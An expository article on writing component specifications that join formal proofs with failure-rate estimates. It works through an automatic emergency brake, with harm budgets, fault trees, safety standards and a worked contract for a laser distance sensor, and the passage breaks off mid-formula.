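# Component specifications that connect formal verification with probabilistic safety assurance

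## Why proofs and failure rates need a common specification

A component specification states what one part of a system must do at its interface with the other parts, and under which conditions. Engineers who have to show that a system is safe can use these specifications to connect mathematical proofs about how a part behaves with estimates of how often things go wrong, two kinds of evidence that are hard to combine.

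An automatic emergency brake, which slows a car that has come too close to the vehicle ahead, needs both proofs and failure rates. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a software tool for verifying such systems, divides a simplified brake into a perception system that estimates the distance to the car ahead, a controller that turns the estimate into a throttle signal, and an actuator that accelerates or brakes. An engineer might claim both that the controller always brakes when the estimated distance is short and that the car crashes on fewer than one in a million demands, which are occasions when the brake has to act.

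A claim that a car's controller always behaves correctly covers every input the controller could receive, however unlikely, so a single exception refutes it. A claim about the car's crash rate allows exceptions but limits their number, and it also depends on things outside the first claim, such as how often it snows and how worn the tyres are. Neither claim implies the other. A car with a perfect controller can still crash if its radar reads forty metres when the gap is ten, and a car with an excellent safety record may contain a controller that fails on an input that has not yet occurred.

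### Requirement, specification and assumption

In *The meaning of requirements* (1997), the software engineer Michael Jackson supplied the vocabulary for relating proofs and failure rates. The paper separates the machine (the computer and the program to be written) from the environment in which it will work. A requirement is a condition in the environment that the customer wants the machine to bring about. A specification is a condition on the events and states that the machine and environment share at their interface. Environmental assumptions, which Jackson calls environment assertions, are facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does.

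His example is a lift. The customer wants the lift car to come when someone presses the button, but the computer cannot move the car. It can only switch a motor and read a sensor at each floor. Facts about the lift close the gap, for instance that a rising car halts 8 inches after the motor goes off. Jackson writes the relationship as

E, S ⊢ R

where E is the set of environmental assumptions, S the specification and R the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from E and S by deduction, with no further knowledge of the environment.

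For the brake, R could be that the car never comes within some minimum distance of the car ahead. S would be that the controller outputs a full-braking signal whenever the distance estimate falls below a danger threshold for the current speed. E then has to include at least the facts that the estimate is accurate to within a given error and that full braking reduces the speed by a given amount. Vin and colleagues write these facts down as the specifications of the perception system and the actuator. They are assumptions for the controller, and the teams that build the sensors and the brakes are obliged to make them true. Jackson makes the same point about operating systems, where the programs that run on a kernel are part of the environment for the people who write the kernel. Because one component's obligation is its neighbour's assumption, specifications for the individual components can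 be combined into a claim about the whole car.

A requirement usually cannot serve as a specification without being rewritten. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) shows why with the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The requirement is that entries never exceed payments. But the turnstile's computer detects only coins and pushes on the barrier, not entries, and it can only lock or unlock the barrier. The specification therefore has to be written in terms of coins, pushes and locks, and can refer only to events that have already happened. For the same reason, the controller's programmer cannot use "never hit the car in front" as an instruction.

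Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, apply Jackson's distinction to safety engineering. Once engineers are satisfied that the requirements would make the system safe, they must still show that the specification achieves the requirements under the assumptions about the environment, and that the implementation meets the specification. They must also show that anything else in the implementation does no unacceptable harm. For example, a program that needs a few trigonometric functions may include an entire mathematics library. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the assumptions about the environment to be often the most difficult and error-prone part of the work.

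### Contracts, proofs and assurance cases

A contract is a component specification written as a pair: assumptions A about the component's surroundings, and a guarantee G that must hold whenever those assumptions are met. A component satisfies the contract if A ⇒ G is true of it. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, compare a contract to the information in a component's datasheet. In their illustrative braking example, one assumption of the vehicle's contract is that the speed command lies between 0 and 6 metres per second. The guarantee is that the actual speed at the next step is not negative and lies within half a metre per second of the command. If a command of 9 metres per second arrives, the vehicle can do anything without breaking its contract.

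Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a model of a component meets its specification. Rushby (2010), in *Formal Methods And Argument-based Safety Cases*, compares it to the calculations that engineers in older disciplines perform on models of their designs, with logic in place of calculus. Its great advantage over testing is that one proof can cover all the behaviours of the model, including those that no tester would think to try. This is possible because a finite formula such as x < y stands for infinitely many pairs of numbers.

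Proofs and test results are both used in an assurance case, which argues from evidence through intermediate claims that a system is acceptably safe. The brake's assurance case would have the claim about crashes at the top, claims about perception, control and actuation below it, and the evidence at the bottom, perhaps a proof for the controller and track measurements for the actuator. Each step in the argument needs a reason why the lower claims establish the higher one. Careless cases go wrong here, because "we proved the controller correct" and "we crashed twice in two million simulated demands" cannot be combined until someone has worked out what each contributes to the claim above.

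### Probability and confidence

Vin and colleagues imagine a regulator who demands that a car keep its minimum distance in at least y% of cases "with z confidence". Here y is a probability describing how often the brake succeeds, and z is how strongly the evidence supports the stated bound. Suppose one brake has met ten demands without failing and another has met ten million. Both may well fail less than once in a million demands, but only the second record gives much reason to think so.

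Bloomfield and Rushby express confidence as a subjective probability. Someone who is 95% confident that a thorough examination of a design has worked puts the chance that the design still contains faults at 5%. That 5% is not a failure rate, because a faulty brake might fail once in a hundred demands or once in a billion. Deriving a bound on the failure rate from confidence in the design requires a further argument.

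Software can have a failure rate because the sequence of inputs it receives from the world is random. The program itself does not wear out, and Butler and Finelli note in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that it is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. A bug that causes a failure will cause it again whenever the same circumstances recur. A failure probability therefore belongs to a component together with its operational profile, the probability distribution of the situations and inputs it meets in use. The same brake may have a different failure probability in Norway than in Arizona, even if its code is unchanged.

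### What testing alone can support

Running a system and counting its failures takes too long to establish the low failure rates that matter most. Bloomfield and Rushby start from the rule that if a system has run for n hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about one half. (The rule follows from treating every failure rate as equally plausible beforehand, which makes the chance of surviving m further hours n/(n + m).) Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the level expected for catastrophic failures in commercial aircraft, therefore takes about 10⁹ failure-free hours, or around 115,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need more than a century.

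Butler and Finelli get a still larger figure, 1.14 million years for a single copy, because their target is 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission rather than per hour. They also convert the target into a rate per input. A flight controller that handles ten inputs a second processes 360,000 of them in ten hours, so each input may cause a failure with a probability of no more than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Testing is feasible in principle for a system that, unlike a real-time control system, handles few inputs and runs much faster on the test bench than in service. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, they calculate 1.32 years.

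Testing works for modest targets, but Rushby puts the practical limit of statistically valid random testing at a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the conditions are demanding even at 10⁻³. Testers must draw tests at random from an accurate operational profile, reproduce the real surroundings, judge every outcome correctly, and argue that the future will resemble the past. Vin and colleagues also stress that any change to the system, such as retraining one learned part, invalidates earlier whole-system test results.

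Commercial aircraft nevertheless have a safety record consistent with the target, so engineers must be relying on something besides tests. Exactly what they rely on has been contentious for decades. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) recalls that in the 1980s the reliability researcher Bev Littlewood began asking how Airbus had turned a requirement, a 10⁻⁹ probability of catastrophic failure per flight, into a fact claimed in sales talk for its computer-controlled flight systems.

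### What proof alone can support

When counting failures takes too long, an alternative is to try to prove that none will occur, but such a proof is about a model of the system. Rushby lists what else must be true for the proof to apply to the real system: the model represents the design faithfully, the implementation matches the design, the model of the environment is faithful, and the calculation contains no errors. These are claims about the world or about people's work, and a theorem prover cannot establish all of them by reasoning within the model.

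Jackson gives the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, where a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator was required to show "shut" exactly when the valve was shut, but it showed whether current was on in the electromagnet that moved the valve. An engineer could have given a valid proof that the indicator tracked the current perfectly. Meeting the requirement also depended on the assumption that the valve always follows its electromagnet, which was false that day.

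Proving each component correct does not solve the problem either. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that many of the worst recent failures arose from unanticipated interactions among components that all met their requirements. Assumptions about the physical world also rarely hold without exception, since sensors drift and brake pads overheat. A proof that assumes "the distance estimate is accurate to within a metre" establishes what happens when the estimate is that accurate, but not how often it is.

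### Joining the two

The central idea is to prove that the guarantee follows from the assumptions, then estimate how often the assumptions fail. Rushby describes this pattern for computers that must survive hardware faults, where a proof shows that the design tolerates every fault within the assumptions and a probabilistic analysis estimates how likely the assumptions are to hold. If the proof is sound, the guarantee can fail only when at least one assumption has failed. A bound on how often that happens, plus an allowance for mistakes in the proof and its model, is therefore also a bound on how often the guarantee fails.

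Rushby's worked example is a pair of identical controllers whose outputs a checker compares. If the outputs agree, the checker passes them on; if they differ, it signals a fault. The checker therefore misses any fault that makes both controllers produce the same wrong output. Rushby uses a model checker, a program that searches for behaviours that violate a property, to find such loopholes, and arrives at four assumptions under which the design is provably correct. The next step is to assess how likely each assumption is to be violated and change the design to eliminate the most likely violations.

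The same approach applies to the emergency brake of Vin and colleagues. It has a radar whose maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, a laser sensor with a guarantee for air free of rain and snow, and a camera with no guarantee. The perception system outputs the median of the three readings. When the car ahead is wide enough and the air is clear, the radar and laser readings both lie within the permitted error, which proves that the median does too, whatever the camera reports. How often drivers meet narrow vehicles or snow, and how well the system performs when they do, have to be measured.

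A proof and a measurement can be combined only if they refer to the same assumption, so they need a common specification. Suppose the proof about the controller needs every distance estimate to be within one metre of the truth, and the team testing the sensors reports an average error of 0.4 metres. With that average, the error could still exceed one metre on nearly four demands in ten. The testers should have counted the demands on which the error exceeded one metre, but they could have known this only from a written specification shared with the team doing the proof.

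### Why learned components make this hard

The camera in that brake is a learned component. Its behaviour comes from training on examples, and nobody wrote down how it should work. Bloomfield and Rushby regard its inner workings as too opaque for engineers to understand its design in the detail that high confidence in conventional software depends on.

A complete specification is often missing as well. For a distance estimate, a tester can compare the output with the true distance and count the errors, even without a proof. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, ask what the specification would be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. They call writing formal specifications for learned components "hard, perhaps even impossible" for tasks that amount to a version of the Turing test. They propose specifying the whole system, or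 a part of it large enough to describe precisely. For example, "Keep a minimum distance from every object" gives engineers a clear requirement without mentioning a learned component, though a proof about the controller will still need some assumption about what the camera delivers.

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to trust the learned component as little as possible and to guard it with a simpler component that checks or overrides its output while the system runs. They concede that this is awkward in a car. A guard against collisions also has to perceive other vehicles, which is difficult without machine learning. If the guard uses machine learning, someone has to specify what its perception must do and find out how often it fails.

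## Setting a tolerable rate of harm and dividing it among components

How often a component may fail depends on how much harm people will accept from the whole system. Engineers therefore identify the ways the system could hurt someone, set a tolerable rate for each kind of harm, trace which component failures lead to that harm, and give each component a share of the rate. A harm budget is the tolerable rate for the whole system, divided among its components.

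### Identifying the hazards

Bloomfield and Rushby define a hazard as a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. For an emergency brake, the obvious hazard is that the car fails to slow down behind a stationary vehicle. But incorrect braking can also cause severe harm, as Rueß and Burton (2022) note in *Safe AI*, a white paper that shares the running example of an emergency brake. If a car stops dead on a clear motorway, the driver behind may run into it.

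Analysts search for hazards with structured questions. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they ask what would happen if each output of the design were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that AI components may need further questions, such as what would happen if the output were biased or a lie. When a system does something new, experience offers little guidance, so engineers also build prototypes and run simulations.

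The design changes during the analysis. If fire is a hazard, engineers may remove the fuel and the sources of ignition, or they may install a suppression system and then have to consider what happens when it fails. Bloomfield and Rushby caution that even the best methods are imperfect and depend on their users' skill. If analysts miss a hazard, they will not set a budget for it.

### Choosing a tolerable rate

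Engineers usually define risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency. If the severity is fixed, for example at one death, they can limit the risk only by limiting how often the harm happens.

In commercial aviation, the relevant harm is a "catastrophic failure condition", which would prevent the aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. Regulators expect no such failure in the operational life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights, averaging about 90 minutes each. One failure in 10⁹ flights is one in 1.5 × 10⁹ hours, so the target is about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

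For cars, the natural comparison is with human drivers. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and there are a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a target of one death per billion miles for self-driving cars. At an average of 30 miles per hour, a billion miles takes about 33 million hours, so the target is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. They round this to "around 10⁻⁷", which is about three times as lenient. For example, if ten million cars were each driven 400 hours a year, they would cause 120 deaths a year at the first rate and 400 at the second.

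The public might not accept even a tenfold improvement. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who called a ratio of ten to one "nowhere near good enough". Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year, and Diess thought 320 deaths caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. A target 100 or 1,000 times better than human drivers would be roughly 3 × 10⁻⁹ or 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per hour, which is close to the aircraft target or stricter. Bloomfield and Rushby call such figures speculative, since the right target depends on how many systems are in use, how people use them and what harm they can do.

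### Fault trees and the harm budget

A fault tree is a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to a harm. The analyst writes the event to avoid, such as "the car fails to brake when it should", at the top, then its immediate causes below it, then the causes of those, until each branch ends in an event that can be assigned a probability. An OR gate joins causes when any one is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur. The probability at an OR gate is at most the sum of the probabilities below it, whether or not the failures are related. Engineers can multiply the probabilities below an AND gate only if the failures are independent.

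The emergency brake fails if perception, control or the physical brakes fail, so its fault tree has an OR gate at the top. In the brake of Vin and colleagues, perception outputs the median of three sensor readings. The median is wrong only if at least two readings are, so an AND gate joins each pair of sensors. Suppose the radar and the laser each give a wrong reading on one demand in 1,000 and the camera on one in 200. If these errors were independent, the radar and laser would contribute 10⁻⁶ and each of the other two pairs 5 × 10⁻⁶, for a total of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. But snow can blind the laser and the camera together, and multiplying their error rates then gives far too small a number.

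To set a budget, engineers work through the same tree from the top down. In an illustrative example, the brake may cause at most 10⁻⁷ harms per hour, the car meets 10⁻² emergency demands per hour (one every 100 hours of driving), and half of all missed demands hurt someone. If p is the probability that the brake misses a demand, then

10⁻² × p × ½ ≤ 10⁻⁷, so p ≤ 2 × 10⁻⁵

The brake may miss one demand in 50,000. One way to divide this allowance is as follows.

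| Part of the system | Failures allowed per demand (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Perception | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Control | 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Brakes | 0.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Reserve for causes missing from the tree | 0.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

Designers choose how to split the allowance. Here perception gets most of it because it is the hardest part to make reliable. Even so, showing with 95% confidence that perception stays within its share would take roughly 200,000 test demands without a failure. The controller can be given a smaller share because it is simple enough to verify formally.

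Every number in the calculation is an assumption about the world. If the car met ten times as many emergencies, as it might in a dense city, the allowance would fall to 2 × 10⁻⁶ per demand. If instead only the car target changed, from 10⁻⁷ to the unrounded 3 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, the allowance would fall to 6 × 10⁻⁶ per demand. The target also covers the whole car, so a manufacturer that allocated all of it to the emergency brake would have nothing left for steering or lane changes.

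Unnecessary braking needs a separate budget in a different unit, because it can happen at any time and not only in an emergency. If the manufacturer allows another 10⁻⁷ harms per hour for it, and one unnecessary stop in 100 hurts someone (again illustrative figures), the car may brake unnecessarily once in 100,000 hours. A more sensitive perception system will miss fewer obstacles but brake unnecessarily more often, so reducing one kind of failure can push the other over its budget. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) treats safety assurance as an optimisation problem for this reason.

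### Integrity levels and road-vehicle standards

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, groups reliability targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). It has one scale for safety functions needed at most once a year and another for those needed more often or continuously.

| Level | Up to one demand a year: dangerous failures per demand | More frequent or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
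|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A car driven 400 hours a year would meet about four demands, which puts its brake on the hourly scale. The illustrative allowance of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per demand would fall under SIL 4 on the per-demand scale, but an engineer cannot use that scale to find the brake's level.

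A level is a target. For random hardware faults, engineers can calculate a failure rate from data about the parts. For software, the standard sets out development methods that become stricter as the level rises, but following them all does not give a team a measured failure rate. Carmakers use ISO 26262, an adaptation of IEC 61508 whose levels depend on how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily the driver could prevent it.

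These standards deal with malfunctions, meaning broken hardware and design mistakes. But a camera system can miss a pedestrian in dark clothing without malfunctioning. ISO 21448 covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency can be a gap in the specification or a limit on the electronics' performance.

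Under ISO 21448, manufacturers identify hazards, evaluate the risks and specify acceptance criteria for the risk that remains. *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022), a conference paper on self-driving cars, distinguishes an acceptance criterion from a validation target. The criterion determines whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the target is the number of hours or representative miles of testing needed to show that the car meets the criterion. According to the paper, current approaches to setting criteria rely heavily on databases of fatal accidents and studies of ordinary driving.

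ISO 21448 is open to interpretation on how to validate a car numerically. In *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, a set of slides from the German Aerospace Center, Putze (2023) mainly asks how the standard requires or suggests doing this. She first adjusts the standard's terms for risk, and she also proposes improvements to its guidance on validation.

ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) is a more specific document for AI in road vehicles. ISO published it in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", a form that ISO uses for interim documents. The specification covers unsafe vehicle behaviour that results from insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in AI elements, and it concentrates on machine learning. It remains available, but ISO is preparing a replacement. ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026, and has abandoned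 two projects that would have revised it as a two-part specification. On 7 October 2026 ISO registered a project for the first part of a full International Standard, on definitions and concepts, and a second project on general requirements and a safety lifecycle for AI. DIN, the German standards body, also lists two companion reports begun in June 2026, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

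### From a share of the budget to a requirement on a learned component

A share of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ failures per demand is of little use without a definition of a perception failure. Rueß and Burton derive this definition by working backwards from the safety envelope S, a set of situations known to be safe enough. For the brake, these are the situations in which the car can still keep its minimum distance.

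The perception system turns what the sensors detect into a context model, an internal picture of the surroundings, and the controller acts on that picture. The controller's weakest precondition, wp(controller)(S), is the set of all pictures that lead it to act in a way that keeps the car inside S. The specification for perception is then

x ∈ S ⇒ perception(x) ∈ wp(controller)(S)

The formula means that whenever the real situation x is safe, perception must give the controller a picture on which it will act safely. The left-hand side describes the road and the right-hand side describes the car's internal picture, so a usable requirement has to relate the two.

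Suppose a car approaching a stationary vehicle needs 30 metres to stop, and its controller brakes fully once the estimated gap falls below 35 metres. When the true gap is 30 metres, the last moment to brake, an estimate of 34 metres still triggers the brake but an estimate of 36 metres does not, so perception may overestimate the gap by anything less than 5 metres. Underestimates of any size meet this requirement, though they count against the budget for unnecessary braking. If the engineers had asked for accuracy "within 5 metres", they would have counted large underestimates against perception's share, even though these do not delay braking.

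With a requirement like this, the perception and control teams can work largely separately. A new controller needs no new analysis of perception if it acts safely on every estimate that the old one handled safely, that is, if wp(old controller)(S) ⊆ wp(new controller)(S). (Rueß and Burton print this inclusion the other way round, which would permit a new controller that needs better estimates than perception delivers.) Rueß and Burton present the method as initial ideas that need testing on real systems, and they expect engineers will have to simplify their models to make it feasible.

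Burton adds the probability. His paper starts from a contract with assumptions A and a guarantee G. Since nobody can prove that a realistic perception system keeps its contract on every input, he replaces that demand with the condition

P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC

where AC is the acceptance criterion and the probability depends on the operational profile. For the illustrative perception share, AC is 1 − 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.999985. Engineers never know that profile exactly, so Burton regards any measured failure rate as an approximation of the rate on the road.

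His causal model describes how a learned component fails. A cause, such as a training set with too few night-time pictures, leaves an insufficiency in the trained model, such as a poor ability to recognise people in dark clothing. The insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition occurs, such as a pedestrian in dark clothing on an unlit road. The trained model then makes an error and classifies the road as clear. The error becomes a failure unless later processing catches it, for instance by comparing the camera's output with the radar's.

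Engineers can intervene at each of these steps by balancing the training set, searching for triggering conditions in tests, or adding checks that run while the car drives. Burton calls the proportion of errors that such checks detect their diagnostic coverage. If a radar check catches 90% of the camera's dangerous misses (an illustrative figure), the camera can miss pedestrians on 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ of demands, ten times the perception share, and the system still stays within its budget. The 90% has to hold for the errors that lead to missed demands, because a check that catches many harmless errors and few dangerous ones could have the same overall coverage.

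Burton uses "validation target" more broadly than the conference paper on acceptance criteria does. He means a threshold for any measured property that supports the claim, such as robustness to sensor noise. Meeting all the validation targets does not prove that a component meets the acceptance criterion, and Burton calls the remaining step a "leap of faith" that good evidence should make as small as possible.

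### Averages that hide dangerous errors

Developers of learned components usually report averages, such as precision, the proportion of reported objects that are really there, and recall, the proportion of real objects that the model reports. Burton considers such measures of limited use for safety because they do not show how the errors are distributed.

Suppose a pedestrian is in view for 20 successive camera images, and the brake fails only if the model, which has a recall of 99%, misses the person in five images in a row. If its misses are independent from image to image, the chance of five in a row is less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ per pedestrian. But a model with the same recall could instead detect 99 out of 100 pedestrians in every image and never detect the hundredth, who is wearing dark clothing. The brake would then fail on 1% of demands, more than 600 times the perception share.

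Burton's requirement for a pedestrian detector applies to each person rather than to the average image. In any sequence of N images, the detector must correctly detect every pedestrian within the critical range, with a detection rate and position error good enough to avoid a collision. Engineers must set these values for the particular car and its surroundings. Burton also suggests that some scattered false alarms may be worth accepting to reduce misses, since later processing can filter out false alarms more easily than it can recover a pedestrian the model missed.

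### Accidents without a component failure

A fault tree built from component failures leaves out accidents in which every component meets its specification. Bloomfield and Rushby call these system failures and think many happen because engineers draw the system boundary too narrowly and overlook the people and organisations around it.

One of their examples is the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996. It reused navigation software from Ariane 4. The navigation unit's specification left out the new rocket's trajectory, in which horizontal speed increased faster than on Ariane 4. A value related to that speed became too large for the space the software had reserved for it, and the unit shut down, as the specification required after such an error. The backup unit ran the same software and had already shut down.

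Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards of this sort. STPA treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first list the losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then draw the control structure, which shows the people and devices that command each part of the system, including drivers, managers and regulators, and the feedback they receive. For each command, analysts ask whether it could be hazardous to leave it out, to give it at all, to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they look for scenarios that would produce each hazardous command, including ones in which a controller works as designed but has the wrong information.

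Asking whether emergency braking could stop too soon might reveal the following invented scenario. The perception specification covers gaps from 2 to 150 metres and requires perception to report "no object" outside that range. The controller specification requires the controller to release the brake when there is no object ahead. The car slows to a crawl, comes within 2 metres of the vehicle in front, releases its brake and rolls into it. Both components have met their specifications, and testing each one against its share of the budget would not reveal the problem. The remedy is a new constraint requiring the controller to hold the brake until the car has stopped and the driver has taken over.

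STPA can also find hazards outside the machine. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Jatho and colleagues applied it to a machine-learning system for monitoring drug prescriptions and to a face recognition system used in criminal justice. In both cases they found previously unrecognised hazards that arose from how people and institutions used the system.

The method does not produce probabilities, so it cannot replace the harm budget. Analysts can turn some of its findings into constraints in the component specifications and add others to the fault tree. For example, if drivers sometimes cancel the emergency brake by pressing the accelerator, analysts have to estimate how often this happens on a real demand and deduct it from the 2 × 10⁻⁵.

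## What the specification of a component must contain

To support both formal verification and probabilistic safety assurance, a component specification needs an interface, assumptions, a guarantee, failure modes, a probability bound with its confidence, an operational profile, known dependences on other components, supporting evidence and a version. The laser distance sensor in the emergency brake shows what each part is for.

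### The parts and what depends on them

The interface lists what passes into and out of the component. Vin and colleagues use four lists: inputs from other components, outputs to other components, values sensed from the environment, and actions on the environment. Every entry has a type, such as a decimal number, so software can reject a design that feeds a camera image into a port meant for distances. If two teams describe the interface differently, the proof about the controller and the tests of the sensor may concern different quantities, in which case nobody can combine the results.

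*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) lists sensor quality, environmental conditions, limits on delay, and shifts in the kind of data a model receives among the assumptions that a specification may contain. If the maker of the laser leaves out "the air is free of snow", the engineers who later estimate how often the assumptions fail will not count snowy days. Seshia and colleagues add that a system should be able to monitor its assumptions while it runs. For example, a guard can take over in snow only if something on the car detects the snow.

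The guarantee has to cover how late a reading can arrive as well as how accurate it is. If a reading is correct to the centimetre but arrives two seconds late, a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 20 metres per second has travelled 40 metres in the meantime. The proof that the car stops in time depends on this delay, so it fails if the guarantee covers only the reading's accuracy when the sensor took it.

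Failure modes are the ways a component can break its guarantee. In the simulated brake of Vin and colleagues, the radar sometimes reads too high when the car ahead is narrow, and the laser sometimes reads too low in rain or snow. High readings delay braking and low readings cause unnecessary braking, so they count against different budgets. The direction of the error also changes the fault tree. If the radar reads too high while the laser reads too low, the median is the camera's reading, so perception is still right if the camera is. An analyst who knew only that both sensors were wrong would count this as a perception failure.

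A probability bound needs a unit, such as per reading or per demand. Suppose the laser takes 200 readings during one demand and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, about 2% of demands contain at least one wrong reading. An engineer who mistook the rate per reading for the rate per demand would underestimate the latter by a factor of almost 200 when checking the sensor against its budget.

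The specification must also define the confidence attached to the bound. For Vin and colleagues, 95% confidence means that if engineers repeated the whole test many times, at least 95% of the bounds they calculated would be correct. Bloomfield and Rushby instead describe confidence as a degree of belief. Anyone who combines the two kinds of figure has to justify doing so, and can see the need only if the specification records which kind each figure is.

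The operating conditions set the range of situations, and the operational profile sets how often each occurs. A laser tested mostly at gaps of 20 metres can have a good overall failure rate but perform badly at 100 metres. With the profile and the results for each distance, a manufacturer whose cars drive mostly on motorways can at least reweight that rate to match the distances its cars encounter.

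The list of known dependences records shared causes of failure, such as snow or a common power cable, so that an analyst can see where multiplying failure probabilities would be wrong.

A contract also doesn't show that the component satisfies it. Sljivo (2018), in *Assurance Aware Contract-based Design for Safety-Critical Systems*, explains that engineers can verify a design by checking contracts against each other, but need further evidence that the real system behaves as the contracts specify. Building the safety argument and its evidence can cost more than developing the system, so Sljivo links contracts to both so that they can be supplied with the component. A carmaker that buys a sensor without its evidence may have to repeat the manufacturer's tests.

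Finally, the specification must identify the exact hardware and software it covers and, for a learned component, the trained model and its training data. Zheng and colleagues treat specifications as versioned documents that change with the model, the data and the operating conditions. If a supplier retrains a model without issuing a new version of the specification, the assurance case will rest on tests of a model that is no longer in the car.

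### A specification for a distance sensor

In words, a full specification for the laser might look like this. All the details and figures are illustrative.

| Part | Entry for the laser sensor |
|---|---|
| Interface | Output: the gap in metres from the front bumper to the nearest point of the vehicle ahead, from 0 to 150, or "no vehicle", or "unknown". One reading every 0.05 seconds, delivered 0.05 seconds after measurement |
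| Assumptions | The air is free of rain, snow and fog, and there is a vehicle within 150 metres |
| Guarantee | Every reading is within 1 metre of the gap at the time of measurement |
| Failure modes | Readings too low in rain or snow; "unknown" when the window is dirty |
| Probability and confidence | When the assumptions hold throughout a demand, the guarantee fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000, with 95% confidence |
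| Operational profile | Emergency demands on German roads over one year, of which 90% meet the assumptions |
| Known dependence | Snow and fog also affect the camera; the radar uses the same power supply |
| Evidence | 30,000 test demands in clear air without an error, drawn from the profile |
| Version | Hardware revision C, software 2.4 |

Engineers write the assumptions and the guarantee in temporal logic so that software can check them. Temporal logic adds terms for time to ordinary logic and treats a run of the system as a sequence of steps, here 0.05 seconds apart. "Always p" is true if p holds at every step. "Next x" is the value of x one step later. Vin and colleagues give the example "always speed ≤ next speed", which means that the car never slows down.

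Let d be the true gap and r the sensor's reading, and let "clear" mean that the air is free of rain, snow and fog. The contract for one demand is then

A: always (clear and 0 ≤ d ≤ 150)

G: always (|next r − d| ≤ 1)

The guarantee compares the next reading with the present gap because each reading arrives one step late. It does not apply at the last step of a run, since no reading follows. A reading of "unknown" in clear air breaks the guarantee because it is not a distance within a metre of the gap.

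The controller's designers must allow for the delay. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the gap shrinks by a metre during one step, so a reading can exceed the current gap by up to 2 metres. The controller from the harm-budget example tolerates any overestimate below 5 metres at the last moment to brake, so it can use this sensor.

The position of "always" matters. As written, the contract requires clear air for the whole demand. If a demand lasts ten seconds and rain starts in the last second, the sensor has no obligation during the nine dry seconds either. A stricter contract is

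always (if clear and 0 ≤ d ≤ 150, then |next r − d| ≤ 1)

which requires an accurate reading for every moment at which the conditions hold. A sensor that meets this contract also meets the first one.

The probabilistic part adds two statements about demands drawn from the operational profile:

P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ 0.9999, with 95% confidence

P(A holds) = 0.9

The first follows from the 30,000 demands without an error. Neither covers the remaining 10% of demands, so someone has to measure the sensor's error rate on them. If that rate is 1%, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011, or about one error in 900 demands. This is close to the one in 1,000 that the earlier fault tree used for the laser. More than nine tenths of the errors happen outside the assumptions, where the contract requires nothing, so making the sensor more accurate in clear air would hardly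 reduce the overall rate.

### Why "assumptions imply guarantee" can mislead

In logic, "A implies G" is true whenever A is false. This makes sense for contracts, because the maker of a sensor should not be responsible for how it behaves outside its stated conditions. But it causes problems when someone assigns a probability to the whole implication.

Suppose the maker adds a snow mode to the laser. The new contract assumes that snow is falling and guarantees readings accurate to within a metre. Snow falls on 1% of demands, and the snow mode gives wrong readings on every one of them. The contract still holds with a probability of 0.99, because it is satisfied whenever there is no snow, but the probability of the guarantee given the assumption is 0.

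The two quantities are related by

P(A implies G) = 1 − P(A) × (1 − P(G given A))

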